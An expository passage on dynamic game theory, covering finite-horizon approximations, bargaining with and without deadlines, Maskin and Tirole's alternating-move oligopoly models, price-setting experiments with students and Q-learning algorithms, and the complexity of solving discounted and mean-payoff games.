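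Mailath and colleagues prove the opposite direction with a short argument by contradiction. Suppose strategies in longer and longer games converge, their ε's go to zero, and the limit is not an equilibrium of the endless game. Then after some history a player can gain an amount g > 0 by deviating, measured from the start of the game. Far enough along the sequence, the strategies are so close to the limit that the payoffs with and without the deviation each differ from their limit values by less than g/4. The deviation therefore still gains more than g/2 against these strategies, which is impossible once ε is below g/2. Gains can be measured from the start here because the history stays the same while ε shrinks.

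The partners' game shows why the theorem has to allow for ε. In every finite version, the only exact equilibrium is to sell at once, so the limit of exact equilibria is "always sell". With γ = 0.9, "always keep" is also an equilibrium of the endless game. The limit misses it because in finite versions, however long, it is only an ε-equilibrium. In a game of 50 rounds, the best deviation from "always keep" is to sell in the last round, which gains 0.7 × 0.9^49, or about 0.004, when discounted to the start.

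Without continuity at infinity, the limit of finite solutions can be worthless. Suppose a single player may stop in any round t and receive 1 − 1/t, without discounting, but gets nothing by never stopping. In an H-round version, the best plan is to stop in the last round. As H grows, this plan approaches never stopping, which yields nothing. The endless version has no best plan, because stopping one round later always yields more. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, stopping in round 4 is best, for a value of about 0.547, in the endless version and in every finite one of at least four rounds. He and Sun cite a counterexample from 2003 in which a game with finitely many actions has no subgame-perfect equilibrium because continuity at infinity fails.

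### A pure equilibrium that uses the clock

Every endless discounted turn-based game with finitely many states and actions therefore has a pure Markov perfect equilibrium if strategies may depend on the round number.

For each H, backward induction gives a pure equilibrium of the H-round game. It consists of one decision rule per round, with rounds numbered from the start, and each rule assigns an action to every state. There are only finitely many possible rules for round 1, so one of them, d_1, appears in the solutions for infinitely many H. Infinitely many of those solutions also share a rule d_2 for round 2. Repeating this for every round, each time choosing among the solutions that share all the earlier rules, gives an infinite sequence d_1, d_2, d_3, … such that, for every k, infinitely many of the finite solutions begin with d_1, …, d_k.

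If this sequence were not an equilibrium of the endless game, then in some round t and some state a player could gain an amount g > 0, measured at that point, by deviating. We can choose n large enough that 2γ^n/(1−γ) is less than g, and then choose a finite game that lasts at least until round t+n−1 and whose solution agrees with the sequence up to that round. From round t on, the two games have the same rules for n rounds. Later rounds change the payoffs from deviating and from not deviating by at most γ^n/(1−γ) each, so the deviation would still gain something in the finite game. But the finite solution is an equilibrium from every state in every round, so no deviation from it can gain anything.

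The 1964 theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium that may have to be mixed, while this argument guarantees a pure equilibrium whose strategies may have to depend on the round number. Neither guarantees an equilibrium that is both pure and stationary. The argument also doesn't give an algorithm for finding the equilibrium, because identifying which rule appears infinitely often could require solving infinitely many games.

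The argument also requires finitely many actions, because with infinitely many the same rule may never appear twice. Fudenberg and Levine are among several authors whom He and Sun list as having proved that pure equilibria exist when players take turns, choose from a continuous range and face no chance moves. With chance moves and continuous choices, a pure equilibrium may not exist even in a four-stage game.

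### Bargaining with a deadline

In Ståhl's and Rubinstein's games, two players divide a sum of money, here normalized to 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. A player who rejects a split proposes the next one a round later, when the money is worth only γ times as much. That player therefore moves twice in a row, so the game is turn-based but not strictly alternating-move. It also has infinitely many actions, because a proposer can name any split. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) describes Ståhl's work as pioneering and Rubinstein's as very influential.

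With a deadline after T rounds, both players get nothing if they haven't agreed by then. In the last round the responder accepts anything, so the proposer takes the whole sum. One round earlier, the responder can get 1 by waiting, which is worth γ now, so the proposer offers γ and keeps 1−γ. In general, let x_n be the proposer's share with n rounds left. The responder can wait and receive x_(n−1) a round later, so the proposer has to offer γx_(n−1), and

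x_n = 1 − γx_(n−1), with x_1 = 1.

In equilibrium the responder must accept when indifferent. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, shows why in the two-round game. If the responder accepted only offers above γ, the proposer would have no best offer, because any offer above γ could be made slightly smaller and still be accepted.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the first proposer 1 − γ + γ² − …, with T terms, which is also the solution in the University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* for odd T. For any T, the sum equals

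(1 − (−γ)^T)/(1+γ).

It tends to 1/(1+γ), but it jumps from one side of this limit to the other with every extra round:

| Rounds T | First proposer's share, γ = 0.9 | First proposer's share, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.048 |
| 11 | 0.691 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.319 |
| 101 | 0.526 | 0.685 |
| Limit | 0.526 | 0.503 |

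The distance from the limit is γ^T/(1+γ). A deadline a hundred rounds away has almost no effect at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the outcome still depends heavily on who would make the last proposal, even though the players agree in the first round and never reach the deadline.

### Bargaining without a deadline

Rubinstein's endless game has no last proposal to work backward from. If every proposer asks for the same share x, the responder must be indifferent between accepting 1−x now and receiving x a round later. This gives 1−x = γx, so x = 1/(1+γ), which is the limit of the finite games' solutions.

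There is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if strategies may depend on the whole history. Van Damme and colleagues show this with an argument from Shaked and Sutton (1984). Let M be the highest payoff that a proposer can get in any equilibrium, and m the lowest (strictly, the least upper and greatest lower bounds). A responder who rejects becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, so the responder accepts any offer above γM, and m is at least 1−γM. The responder also gets at least m after rejecting, so M is at most 1−γm. Together these bounds give M − m ≤ γ(M − m). Since γ is below 1, M and m must be equal, and both are 1/(1+γ).

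This is the same contraction argument used for zero-sum games. It works here because an immediate agreement always divides the same sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

### When money comes in whole cents

Rubinstein's result also depends on money being divisible, an assumption that van Damme and colleagues drop by introducing a smallest unit of money. Suppose player 1 always demands a fixed share of the sum, player 2 always demands the rest, and each rejects anything less. If money is divisible, player 1 can do better by asking for a tiny amount more, since player 2 would rather accept than wait a round. If the smallest possible increase is one cent and waiting a round costs less than a cent, player 2 rejects the higher demand, and the original demands are an equilibrium. With interest at 10% a year and one minute between offers, every division of $50,000 into whole cents is an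 equilibrium outcome.

In this version, a deadline can give almost everything to the player who makes the last proposal. Suppose the players divide one dollar in whole cents and γ = 0.995, so that waiting a round costs at most half a cent. The last proposer gets at least 99 cents in the last round. One round earlier, as responder, the same player rejects 98 cents, because 99 cents a round later are worth about 98.5 now. The other player therefore gets at most one cent, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. The last proposer thus gets about 99 cents however many rounds there are. With a perfectly divisible dollar, the first proposer's share would instead tend to about 50 cents as the number of rounds grows.

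van Damme and colleagues call this a discontinuity at T = ∞. It doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine's theorem. The lopsided divisions that survive as T grows are equilibria of the endless game as well, but the endless game has many others, which in the finite games are only ε-equilibria, as "always keep" is in the partners' game. If instead γ stays fixed and the smallest unit g shrinks, the gap between a proposer's best and worst equilibrium payoffs falls below g/(1−γ), and Rubinstein's solution returns. With γ = 0.9 and a dollar in whole cents, that gap is less than ten cents.

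### Repeating a solved episode

The truncation bound holds whatever the players do after round H, so it doesn't specify how they should play from then on. *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) instead divides the endless game into episodes of M rounds and has the players use the same M-round solution in each. Their strategies then depend on the state and on the round within the episode, much as people may follow a weekly or yearly routine. If a pair of such strategies is an equilibrium of the endless game, Sayin calls it an episodic equilibrium.

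Unlike the start of a new game, the start of a new episode leaves the state as it is. A player can therefore deviate in one episode to reach a better state for the next. Let w be the difference between the player's highest and lowest M-round values over all starting states, and suppose no deviation within an episode gains more than e, where e = 0 for an exact solution. Over the whole endless game, the player can then gain at most e in every episode and w at the start of every episode after the first. Discounted, this adds up to

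(γ^M w + e)/(1−γ^M).

Sayin multiplies payoffs by 1−γ, so the bound in the theorem is (γ^M w + e)(1−γ)/(1−γ^M). The result covers games with simultaneous moves and any number of players. It also covers undiscounted long-run average payoffs, where the bound is (w + e)/M.

In the game with two states, three-round episodes have values of 5.75 at player 1's turn, 7.5 at player 2's turn and 0 after the game has ended. So w is 7.5, and with γ = 1/2 the bound is 7.5/7, or about 1.07. The true error is smaller, since player 2 always passes and player 1 could gain only 0.25 by always passing too, or 0.5 if player 2 moves first. With ten-round episodes the bound is below 0.008.

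When rewards lie between 0 and 1, w is at most (1−γ^M)/(1−γ), so the bound for exact solutions is at most γ^M/(1−γ), which is the truncation bound with M in place of H. Turn-based games have pure M-round solutions. At γ = 0.9, the players can therefore repeat a pure 66-round plan forever, and no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, measured from the start of any episode.

Sayin also proves that an exact episodic equilibrium exists for every M, by treating each pair of state and round within the episode as a new state and applying Fink's theorem. But that equilibrium may have to be mixed, and it need not be a solution of the M-round game.

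When an episode is repeated, players may still gain by deviating near its end. With n rounds left, a deviation can gain up to γ^n/(1−γ), and the opportunity returns in every episode. Repeating a suitable stretch of the exact equilibrium d_1, d_2, … from the diagonal argument avoids this problem. All the equilibrium's values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so for any η > 0 there are two rounds, t and a later round u, at which the values of every state agree to within η for both players. The players repeat the rules of rounds t to u−1 for ever. Each return to the start of the cycle replaces the original values with others within η of them. After discounting, no value in the cycle moves by more than η/(1−γ), so a single deviation gains at most 2γη/(1−γ), and any series of deviations at most 2γη/(1−γ)². For every ε > 0, a finite turn-based game therefore has a pure, periodic ε-equilibrium in which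 no deviation gains more than ε at the moment it begins. The cycle can be very long, because the number of clearly different combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of states.

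## 1987 and 1988: two firms that take turns

In Ståhl's and Rubinstein's games, play ends when the players agree. Two firms in the same market, however, keep competing, and each is committed for a while to the price or capacity it last chose. In three papers published in 1987 and 1988, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modeled such firms using infinite-horizon discounted games with alternating moves. In one of these games, backward induction from a distant deadline leads to a stationary equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game, but in another it leads to cycles that depend on the number of rounds left.

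### An action that binds for two rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988), firm 1 chooses an action in odd-numbered rounds and firm 2 in even-numbered rounds. An action, such as a price or a capacity, stays in force for two rounds, so each firm responds to an action its rival cannot yet change. In every round, firm i earns π_i(a_1,a_2), where a_1 and a_2 are the actions in force. When a firm moves, it needs to know only its rival's current action. The state of the game is therefore that action and whose turn it is. A stationary strategy is a reaction function R_i, which gives a response, possibly a random one, to each action of the rival.

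Each firm has two value functions. V_1(a_2) is firm 1's value when it is about to move and the rival's action is a_2. W_1(a_1) is its value when it has just chosen a_1 and the rival is about to move. They satisfy

V_1(a_2) = max over a_1 of [π_1(a_1,a_2) + γW_1(a_1)]

W_1(a_1) = E[π_1(a_1,R_2(a_1)) + γV_1(R_2(a_1))].

By the one-step test, the two reaction functions form a stationary equilibrium exactly when R_1(a_2) attains the maximum in the first equation for every a_2, and the same holds for firm 2.

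Maskin and Tirole give several reasons for considering only Markov strategies. They are the simplest strategies consistent with rational play, and a firm whose rival uses one loses nothing by using one too. They also match what economists usually mean by a reaction. A firm that answers a price cut with its own is trying to win back customers, whereas in the theory of repeated games it is typically carrying out a threat and may also have to consider its own past prices. Strategies that use the whole history also allow many more equilibria, including collusive ones. But the restriction only rules strategies out if older actions no longer affect profits. If every past action still affected profits slightly, a Markov strategy could depend on all of them.

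### Keeping a rival out

The first application is a market with room for only one firm. Each firm chooses a capacity and sells all it can produce, at a price of 1 − q_1 − q_2. A unit costs c, and a firm with positive capacity also pays a fixed cost of f per round. With d = 1 − c, firm 1 earns

q_1(d − q_1 − q_2) − f

if it produces, and nothing if it stays out. A monopolist would choose d/2 and earn d²/4 − f. Maskin and Tirole assume that d²/4 is between f and 2f, so that one firm can make a profit but two cannot.

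If the firms chose once and simultaneously, one of them could produce the monopoly quantity while the other stayed out. In the alternating game, the outsider can enter and try to take over. Suppose it matches the incumbent's capacity q, and the incumbent then leaves for good. The entrant has one bad round followed by a monopoly at capacity q, which is worth

q(d − 2q) − f + (γ/(1−γ)) × (q(d − q) − f).

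Setting this to zero and multiplying by 1−γ gives (2−γ)q² − dq + f = 0. The larger root is the capacity that just deters entry:

q* = (d + √(d² − 4(2−γ)f)) / (2(2−γ)).

The quantity q* exceeds the monopoly quantity d/2 when γ is above 4f/d². In that case, in equilibrium each firm chooses q* if the rival's capacity is below q* and produces nothing otherwise. For lower γ, the monopoly quantity is enough to keep the rival out, so the incumbent produces d/2.

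With d = 1 and f = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8:

| γ | Capacity that deters entry | Incumbent's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.72 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9, an entrant with a capacity of 0.61 would lose about 0.337 in the first round and earn 0.037 in each later round. Those later earnings are worth the same amount in total as the loss, so it would gain nothing by entering. If the incumbent cut its capacity to 0.5, it would earn 0.05 for one round, but the rival would then enter with 0.61 and drive it out.

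As γ approaches 1, the incumbent's profit disappears. This supports Baumol, Panzar and Willig's 1982 argument that the threat of entry can hold a lone firm to competitive prices. γ is close to 1 when firms are patient or when rounds, and therefore commitments, are short.

For every γ, only one equilibrium is symmetric, meaning that both firms use the same reaction function. The proof starts with a firm's best responses, r and r', to two rival capacities, q and q'. Adding the two best-response inequalities cancels the W terms and leaves (q − q')(r − r') ≤ 0, so a larger rival capacity never leads to a larger response. A firm that produces must also choose more capacity than its rival has. Otherwise it could go on playing optimally without ever producing more than the rival, and would lose money in every round in which it produced. Now suppose a firm responds to q with r > q. To stay in the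 market, the rival would have to respond with more than r. But because r is larger than q, the response to r cannot exceed the response to q, which is r. The rival therefore leaves, so a firm always responds by either driving its rival out or leaving the market itself.

Maskin and Tirole also report exactly two asymmetric equilibria when f is large and γ is close to 1. In each, one firm never enters, and the other responds to a rival capacity q with d/2 − q/(2(1+γ)), the best choice for two rounds if the rival leaves after the first. The active firm ends up at the monopoly quantity even when γ is close to 1, so the competitive result depends on symmetry.

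However, this pair fails the one-step test in the example with γ = 0.9. Suppose the firm that is meant to stay out has a capacity of 0.5. The other firm's strategy is then to choose about 0.37 and lose about 0.12 over two rounds, but it could do better by producing nothing until the rival left. If its strategy included this response, the outsider would no longer want to stay out whenever it found the market empty. The original pair is an equilibrium if one firm is already established, but it isn't Markov perfect.

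### Stable prices and price cycles

In the second application, the firms sell identical goods and choose prices. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices share it. With simultaneous moves and no memory, competition drives the price to cost or one step above it. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, show that taking turns changes this outcome.

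In their example, demand is 1 − p, production costs nothing, and the possible prices are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. Numbering the prices from 0 to 6 and measuring profits in units of 1/36 makes the monopoly price 3 and the monopoly profit 9. For γ close to 1 there are at least two symmetric equilibria. With γ = 0.9, the reaction functions are:

| Rival's price | Market profit at that price | Response with a stable price | Response with price cycles |
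|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 or 3, each with probability of about 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 with probability 0.21, otherwise 5 |

In the equilibrium with a stable price, each firm earns 4.5 per round at the monopoly price of 3, for a discounted total of 45. A firm that undercuts to 2 earns 8 immediately, but the rival then cuts its price to 1. The first firm earns nothing in the next round, and its total is only about 40.8. Raising the price doesn't help either, because the rival doesn't follow. Economists call this a kinked demand curve, since a firm loses its customers if it raises its price but gains little by lowering it. Once the price has fallen to 1, each firm would prefer that the other return to 3 first. They randomize, with probabilities that make both firms indifferent between going first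 and waiting.

The other equilibrium is an Edgeworth cycle, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth. The firms undercut each other until the price reaches 0, and then each waits for the other to raise it. The first to do so gives up sales, and the rival undercuts the new price in the next round. With γ = 0.9, the two firms together earn about 4.8 per round on average, just over half the monopoly profit. Each firm undercuts because it correctly expects the other to do the same.

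Maskin and Tirole prove more general results for fine price grids and γ close to 1. Each equilibrium either settles at one price or never settles. A stable price above the monopoly price must yield at least two-thirds of the monopoly profit Π. To see why, let the two firms together earn P at the stable price. A firm could instead undercut to the monopoly price, earn Π, and go back to the stable price on its next turn. At worst it earns nothing in the two rounds after the cut, so staying at the stable price is best only if

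(P/2)(1 + γ + γ²) ≥ Π.

When γ is close to 1, P is therefore at least about 2Π/3. For stable prices below the monopoly price, the bound is 4Π/7. Every grid price between these two limits is the stable price of some equilibrium.

Even in a price cycle, at least one firm earns about a quarter of the monopoly profit or more. A firm can raise its price to just above the monopoly price, wait for the rival's response, and then cut it to just below the monopoly price. If the rival never responds with a price below the monopoly price, the firm can repeat this every four rounds and earn almost a full monopoly profit each time. A separate argument covers responses below the monopoly price. In a symmetric equilibrium, both firms earn at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit, so together they earn at least about half.

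With so many equilibria, the model doesn't predict a single price. Maskin and Tirole narrow the choice by asking what would happen if the firms could renegotiate. After a price cut, both firms might prefer switching to another equilibrium over fighting a price war, but if they could switch, the threat of a war would no longer deter price cuts. Only one symmetric equilibrium avoids this problem when γ is close to 1, and its price settles at the monopoly level.

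Patience has opposite effects in the two applications. A firm that expands its capacity makes its rival produce less, so caring more about the future leads to more capacity and lower profits. A firm that raises its price may lead the rival to charge more later, so patience can support higher prices.

### Whether firms would take turns

Maskin and Tirole assume strict alternation, but they also ask whether firms would choose it. In one version, a firm with no current commitment can act in any round, and a firm can also leave the market for a round. In the price game with γ close to 1, every symmetric alternating equilibrium is still an equilibrium in this version, but no simultaneous one is. Firms that move simultaneously earn almost nothing, so a firm earns more by skipping a round to start taking turns.

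In another version, time is continuous and each commitment ends randomly at rate λ. If the interest rate is r, the equation for V has the same form as before, with λ/(λ+r) in place of γ. The chance that both commitments end at the same instant is zero, so the firms never move simultaneously, though the same firm may move twice in a row.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, Maskin and Tirole (1987) remove the fixed cost, so that both firms can stay in the market, and let them choose quantities. Whether the firms take turns now depends on the version of the model. With random commitments, alternating play is still an equilibrium. But if firms can choose their rounds and γ is close to 1, they end up moving simultaneously, because taking turns makes both produce more and earn less.

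### One finite game that converges and one that cycles

In the quantity game, each firm earns q_i(d − q_i − q_j) per round. There is one equilibrium in which the reaction functions are straight lines, R(q) = a − bq. The slope b is the root between 0 and 1/2 of

γ²b⁴ + 2γb² − 2(1+γ)b + 1 = 0,

and from any starting point both quantities approach d/(3−γb). At γ = 0 this is d/3, the equilibrium when firms choose once and simultaneously, a model that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838. As γ approaches 1, the quantity rises to about 0.37d, and each firm's profit falls about 13% below Cournot's. Each firm produces a little extra because it expects the other to cut back in response, but as both do so, both end up worse off.

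Maskin and Tirole couldn't show that this is the only stationary equilibrium of the endless game. They did prove that it is the limit of the finite games' solutions. In the last round, the firm that moves chooses (d − q)/2, so the slope is b_1 = 1/2. Setting b_0 = 0, the slope with n rounds left is

b_n = 1/(2 + 2γ(1−b_(n−1)) − γ²b_(n−1)²b_(n−2)).

With γ = 0.9, the slopes for one to five rounds left are 0.500, 0.345, 0.319, 0.313 and 0.311. The slope in the endless game is also about 0.311, so a deadline has almost no effect until the last few rounds. Like Shapley's proof, this one uses a contraction, but it applies to pairs of reaction functions instead of values. In 1970, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot had already used numerical methods to solve long finite games without discounting, and their quantities approached the same 0.37d.

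For the price game, Maskin and Tirole could not prove that the finite solutions converge, but they showed that prices in long finite games don't come close to the competitive level. Wallner (1999), in *Sequential moves and tacit collusion*, solved a finite version and found that the reaction functions repeat every three rounds, counting back from the end. The price never settles, and the firms together earn about five-sixths of the monopoly profit on average. Wallner later added discounting in *Price Wars in Finite Sequential Move Price Competition* and found that the three-round cycle remains for γ above 0.75488, while a two-round cycle replaces it for lower γ.

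Leufkens and Peeters (2008) calculated in *Price dynamics and collusion under short-run price commitments* that, on the seven-price grid without discounting, the reaction functions instead settle into a seven-round cycle. One firm raises its price to 4 or more, the other responds with 3, and the next prices are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Over a cycle, the firms together earn an average of 6 per round, two-thirds of the monopoly profit.

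Because of these cycles, the finite solutions have no single stationary limit. With discounting and a three-round cycle, solutions for horizons three rounds apart converge to an equilibrium of the endless game in which strategies depend on the round number. Backward induction does not produce the stable monopoly price, just as it does not produce "always keep" in the partners' game.

### Students setting prices

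Leufkens and Peeters also tested the price game in a laboratory. They used the same seven prices and put 118 students into fixed pairs, some of which moved simultaneously while others took turns. For some pairs, the game ended with a probability of 2% after each round, which corresponds to γ = 0.98, and it happened to last 67 rounds. The other pairs knew that they would play exactly 80 rounds. The results leave out the first 14 rounds and, in the games with a known end, the last six:

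| Ending | Moves | Pairs | Average joint profit (monopoly = 9) | Pairs settled at the monopoly price | Pairs with price cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Simultaneous | 14 | 7.38 | 7 | 4 |
| Random | Alternating | 15 | 8.44 | 13 | 1 |
| Known | Simultaneous | 15 | 8.18 | 12 | 0 |
| Known | Alternating | 15 | 7.87 | 9 | 5 |

When the game ended at random, taking turns raised profits (p = 0.03), as the theory predicts. Most of the alternating pairs settled at the monopoly price, one of the two equilibria in Maskin and Tirole's example. When the ending was known, taking turns made no significant difference to profits. Five of the 15 alternating pairs did produce price cycles, but nine kept to the monopoly price, which backward induction rules out.

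The results from the pairs that moved simultaneously are evidence that people don't play Markov strategies. If these players had ignored earlier rounds, they should have set prices of 0 or 1 and earned at most 5 between them. They earned much more, presumably because they responded to earlier rounds. The alternating pairs may have done the same, so their high profits don't show that they used Maskin and Tirole's reaction functions.

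Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023), in *Sequential Price Setting*, ran an experiment on another model of price competition, Hal Varian's from 1980. When firms move sequentially, prices rise to the monopoly level in the model's only symmetric equilibrium. The results supported the main predictions, but a noticeable share of players set low prices, as in an asymmetric equilibrium.

### Algorithms setting prices

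Computer programs can also learn to play the price game by trial and error. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2021, used Q-learning, a simple method from machine learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of its own price and the rival's. After trying a price, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

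profit in this round + γ × profit in the next round + γ² × the best estimate for the rival's new price.

The γ² appears because the program moves only every second round. At first it picks prices at random, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each, with seven prices and γ = 0.95. In 667 of them, the programs ended with profits above a competitive benchmark and with strategies that were best responses to each other from the prices they were then charging. In 241 of those 667, they settled at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one program to undercut the other in these 241 runs, the price fell for a few rounds and then recovered, and the program that undercut lost more than it gained. The programs were not instructed to collude and could not communicate.

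These outcomes are not Markov perfect equilibria. Q-learning ends with pure strategies, whereas the reaction functions in Maskin and Tirole's example require randomizing at low prices. On a grid of 25 prices, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium of any kind. Instead, prices usually cycled regularly, with the same program always raising its price first and the other benefiting. When the discount factor γ was low, the programs settled on competitive prices, and when it was very close to 1, they failed to learn properly. Klein notes that the programs did no better than the students in Leufkens and Peeters's experiment.

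*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) summarizes Klein's finding as price cycles under sequential play, a description that fits the fine grid better than the coarse one. Siegieda (2026) repeated the simulations and grouped the final prices instead of averaging them. Some runs ended at the monopoly price, some at another stable price, and some in incomplete Edgeworth cycles. Siegieda relates this variety to the many equilibria of the underlying game.

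Researchers have also replaced strict alternation with random timing. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let Q-learning firms change their prices at random moments, much as in Maskin and Tirole's continuous-time version, and vary how far the firms' updates are out of step. *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* studies pricing programs that use neural networks instead of tables. These programs scored 0.69 on an index of collusion when they changed prices simultaneously. Random timing alone reduced collusion by 48%, and with an added delay in observing prices the index fell as low as 0.28. Moving at different times therefore doesn't always help firms collude, though demand in this market also differs from demand in Maskin and Tirole's.

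## 1992 onwards: solving zero-sum games as the discount factor approaches one

Many of Maskin and Tirole's results hold when γ is close to 1. A zero-sum turn-based game still has pure stationary optimal strategies at these values, but they become harder to find as γ approaches 1. Each of Shapley's updates multiplies the error by γ, so making the error a thousand times smaller takes 66 updates at γ = 0.9 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. The number of updates grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

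Writing down γ = 1 − 2^(−50) takes only about 50 binary digits, but the same improvement would then require nearly eight quadrillion updates. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Soleymani and Farina (2026) point out in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that repeated updating doesn't meet this standard when γ is part of the input. In 1992 Anne Condon described a class of games without discounting that turned out to be as hard to solve as discounted games with γ in the input. Nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem.

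### The long-run average payoff

At γ = 1 the discounted sum may not converge. If player 1 receives 1 in every round, the sum is infinite. If player 1 alternately receives 1 and pays 1, the running total keeps switching between 1 and 0. The usual replacement is the average payoff, the limit as N grows of

(r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(N−1))/N.

Under some history-dependent strategies, even this average fluctuates forever, so formal definitions use its upper or lower limit. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) note in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that the choice of limit makes essentially no difference in games without chance.

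For a fixed pair of stationary strategies, (1−γ)V(s) tends to the average payoff as γ approaches 1. For example, if player 1 alternately receives and pays 1, then V is 1 − γ + γ² − …, or 1/(1+γ), so (1−γ)V is (1−γ)/(1+γ), which tends to the average payoff of 0. Vrieze's *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* uses such limits to derive results about average payoffs from results about discounted ones.

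### One optimal pair for every γ near 1

Dean Gillette introduced zero-sum stochastic games with average payoffs in 1957. In *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), Mertens and Neyman credit Gillette, and Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman (1969), with proving that these games have a value when players take turns. Both players also have optimal pure stationary strategies, and one pair of pure stationary strategies is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

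For a fixed pair of pure stationary strategies, the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the gain from any single deviation. Each ratio is either zero for every γ or changes sign only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many pairs and deviations, no gain changes sign once γ is close enough to 1. By the one-step test, a pair that is optimal for one γ in that range is optimal for every γ in it.

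If player 1 uses the strategy from this pair and player 2 uses any stationary strategy, player 1 gets at least the discounted value for every γ near 1. Multiplying by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 shows that player 1's average payoff is at least the limit of (1−γ)V*. Player 2 cannot do better with a strategy that depends on the history, because a stationary strategy always has a stationary best response under the average payoff too. The same argument works for player 2.

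In the game with two states from Shapley's proof, player 1 can collect 5 and end the game, or collect 2 and pass the turn. Player 2 can pay 9 and end the game, or pay 5 and pass. The optimal pair changes twice as γ rises:

| γ | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.422 | end | pass |
| 0.422 to 0.565 | pass | pass |
| above 0.565 | pass | end |

For γ near 1, player 1 collects 2 and then 9, for a total close to 11. But all rewards are zero once the game has ended, so the average payoff is 0 whether player 1 collects both rewards or ends the game at once for 5, and ending at once is also optimal by that measure. A strategy that is optimal for all γ near 1 is always optimal for the average payoff, but the converse is false.

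Turn-taking matters for these results because stationary strategies may not secure the value of the average-payoff game when players move simultaneously, as David Blackwell and Tom Ferguson showed in 1968 with a game called the Big Match. Mertens and Neyman proved that every finite zero-sum game has a value, but the player has to keep track of past payoffs. In each block of rounds, the player uses an optimal strategy for a discount factor that depends on those payoffs.

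The average payoff also makes it harder to get from values to strategies. In a discounted game, anyone who knows V* can find an optimal strategy by choosing the best action in each state. Now suppose payoffs are averaged, and a single player in state A can either stay and collect 1 or move to state B and collect nothing. The only move from B leads back to A and also pays nothing. Both states have an average value of 1, so comparing their values doesn't show that staying is better. Yet a player who always moves to B gets an average of 0.

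The player makes this choice using a second number for each state, its bias b. If g is the average value, an action with reward r that leads to s' scores r − g(s') + b(s'), and the player picks the highest-scoring action among those that preserve the average. With b(A) = 0 and b(B) = −1, staying scores 0 and moving to B scores −2. Dorfman and Zwick prove that without the biases, finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. This is true even if one player's optimal strategy is known, because a best response to it need not be optimal.

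### Simple stochastic games

In Condon's simple stochastic games, each state belongs to player 1, to player 2 or to chance. Player 1 wants to reach a winning terminal state, and player 2 wants to prevent it. *Simple Stochastic Games* (Zielonka, 2018) allows terminal states with different rewards and gives a payoff of 0 to play that never reaches one. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) observes that the game becomes a special case of the average-payoff game if terminal states repeat their rewards forever.

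One can turn a discounted game into a simple stochastic one by treating γ as the chance that play continues. First rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After an action with reward r, play then

- continues as before with probability γ,
- moves to a winning terminal state with probability (1−γ)r, and
- moves to a losing terminal state with probability (1−γ)(1−r).

With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.3, the game continues with probability 0.9, player 1 wins with probability 0.03, and player 1 loses with probability 0.07. The chance that player 1 wins in round t is the expected value of γ^t (1−γ) r_t. Summed over all rounds, this gives (1−γ)V, so maximizing player 1's chance of winning is equivalent to maximizing V.

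In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would give one for discounted turn-based games with γ in the input, and vice versa. The equivalence also covers turn-based games with average payoffs. Converting a simple stochastic game to a discounted one requires a γ so close to 1 that discounting hardly changes the values.

### How close to 1 is close enough

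Suppose player 1 can take a safe option that pays 0.5 per round forever, or toss a coin. Twenty heads in a row lead to a state that pays 1 per round forever, and any tail sends player 1 back to the start. Tossing is better under the average payoff, since player 1 will eventually get the twenty heads. But this takes about 2.1 million tosses on average, so tossing beats the safe option in the discounted game only if γ is above about 1 − 2^(−21), or 0.9999995. Requiring one more head adds only one state, but it halves how far γ can be from 1 for tossing to remain better.

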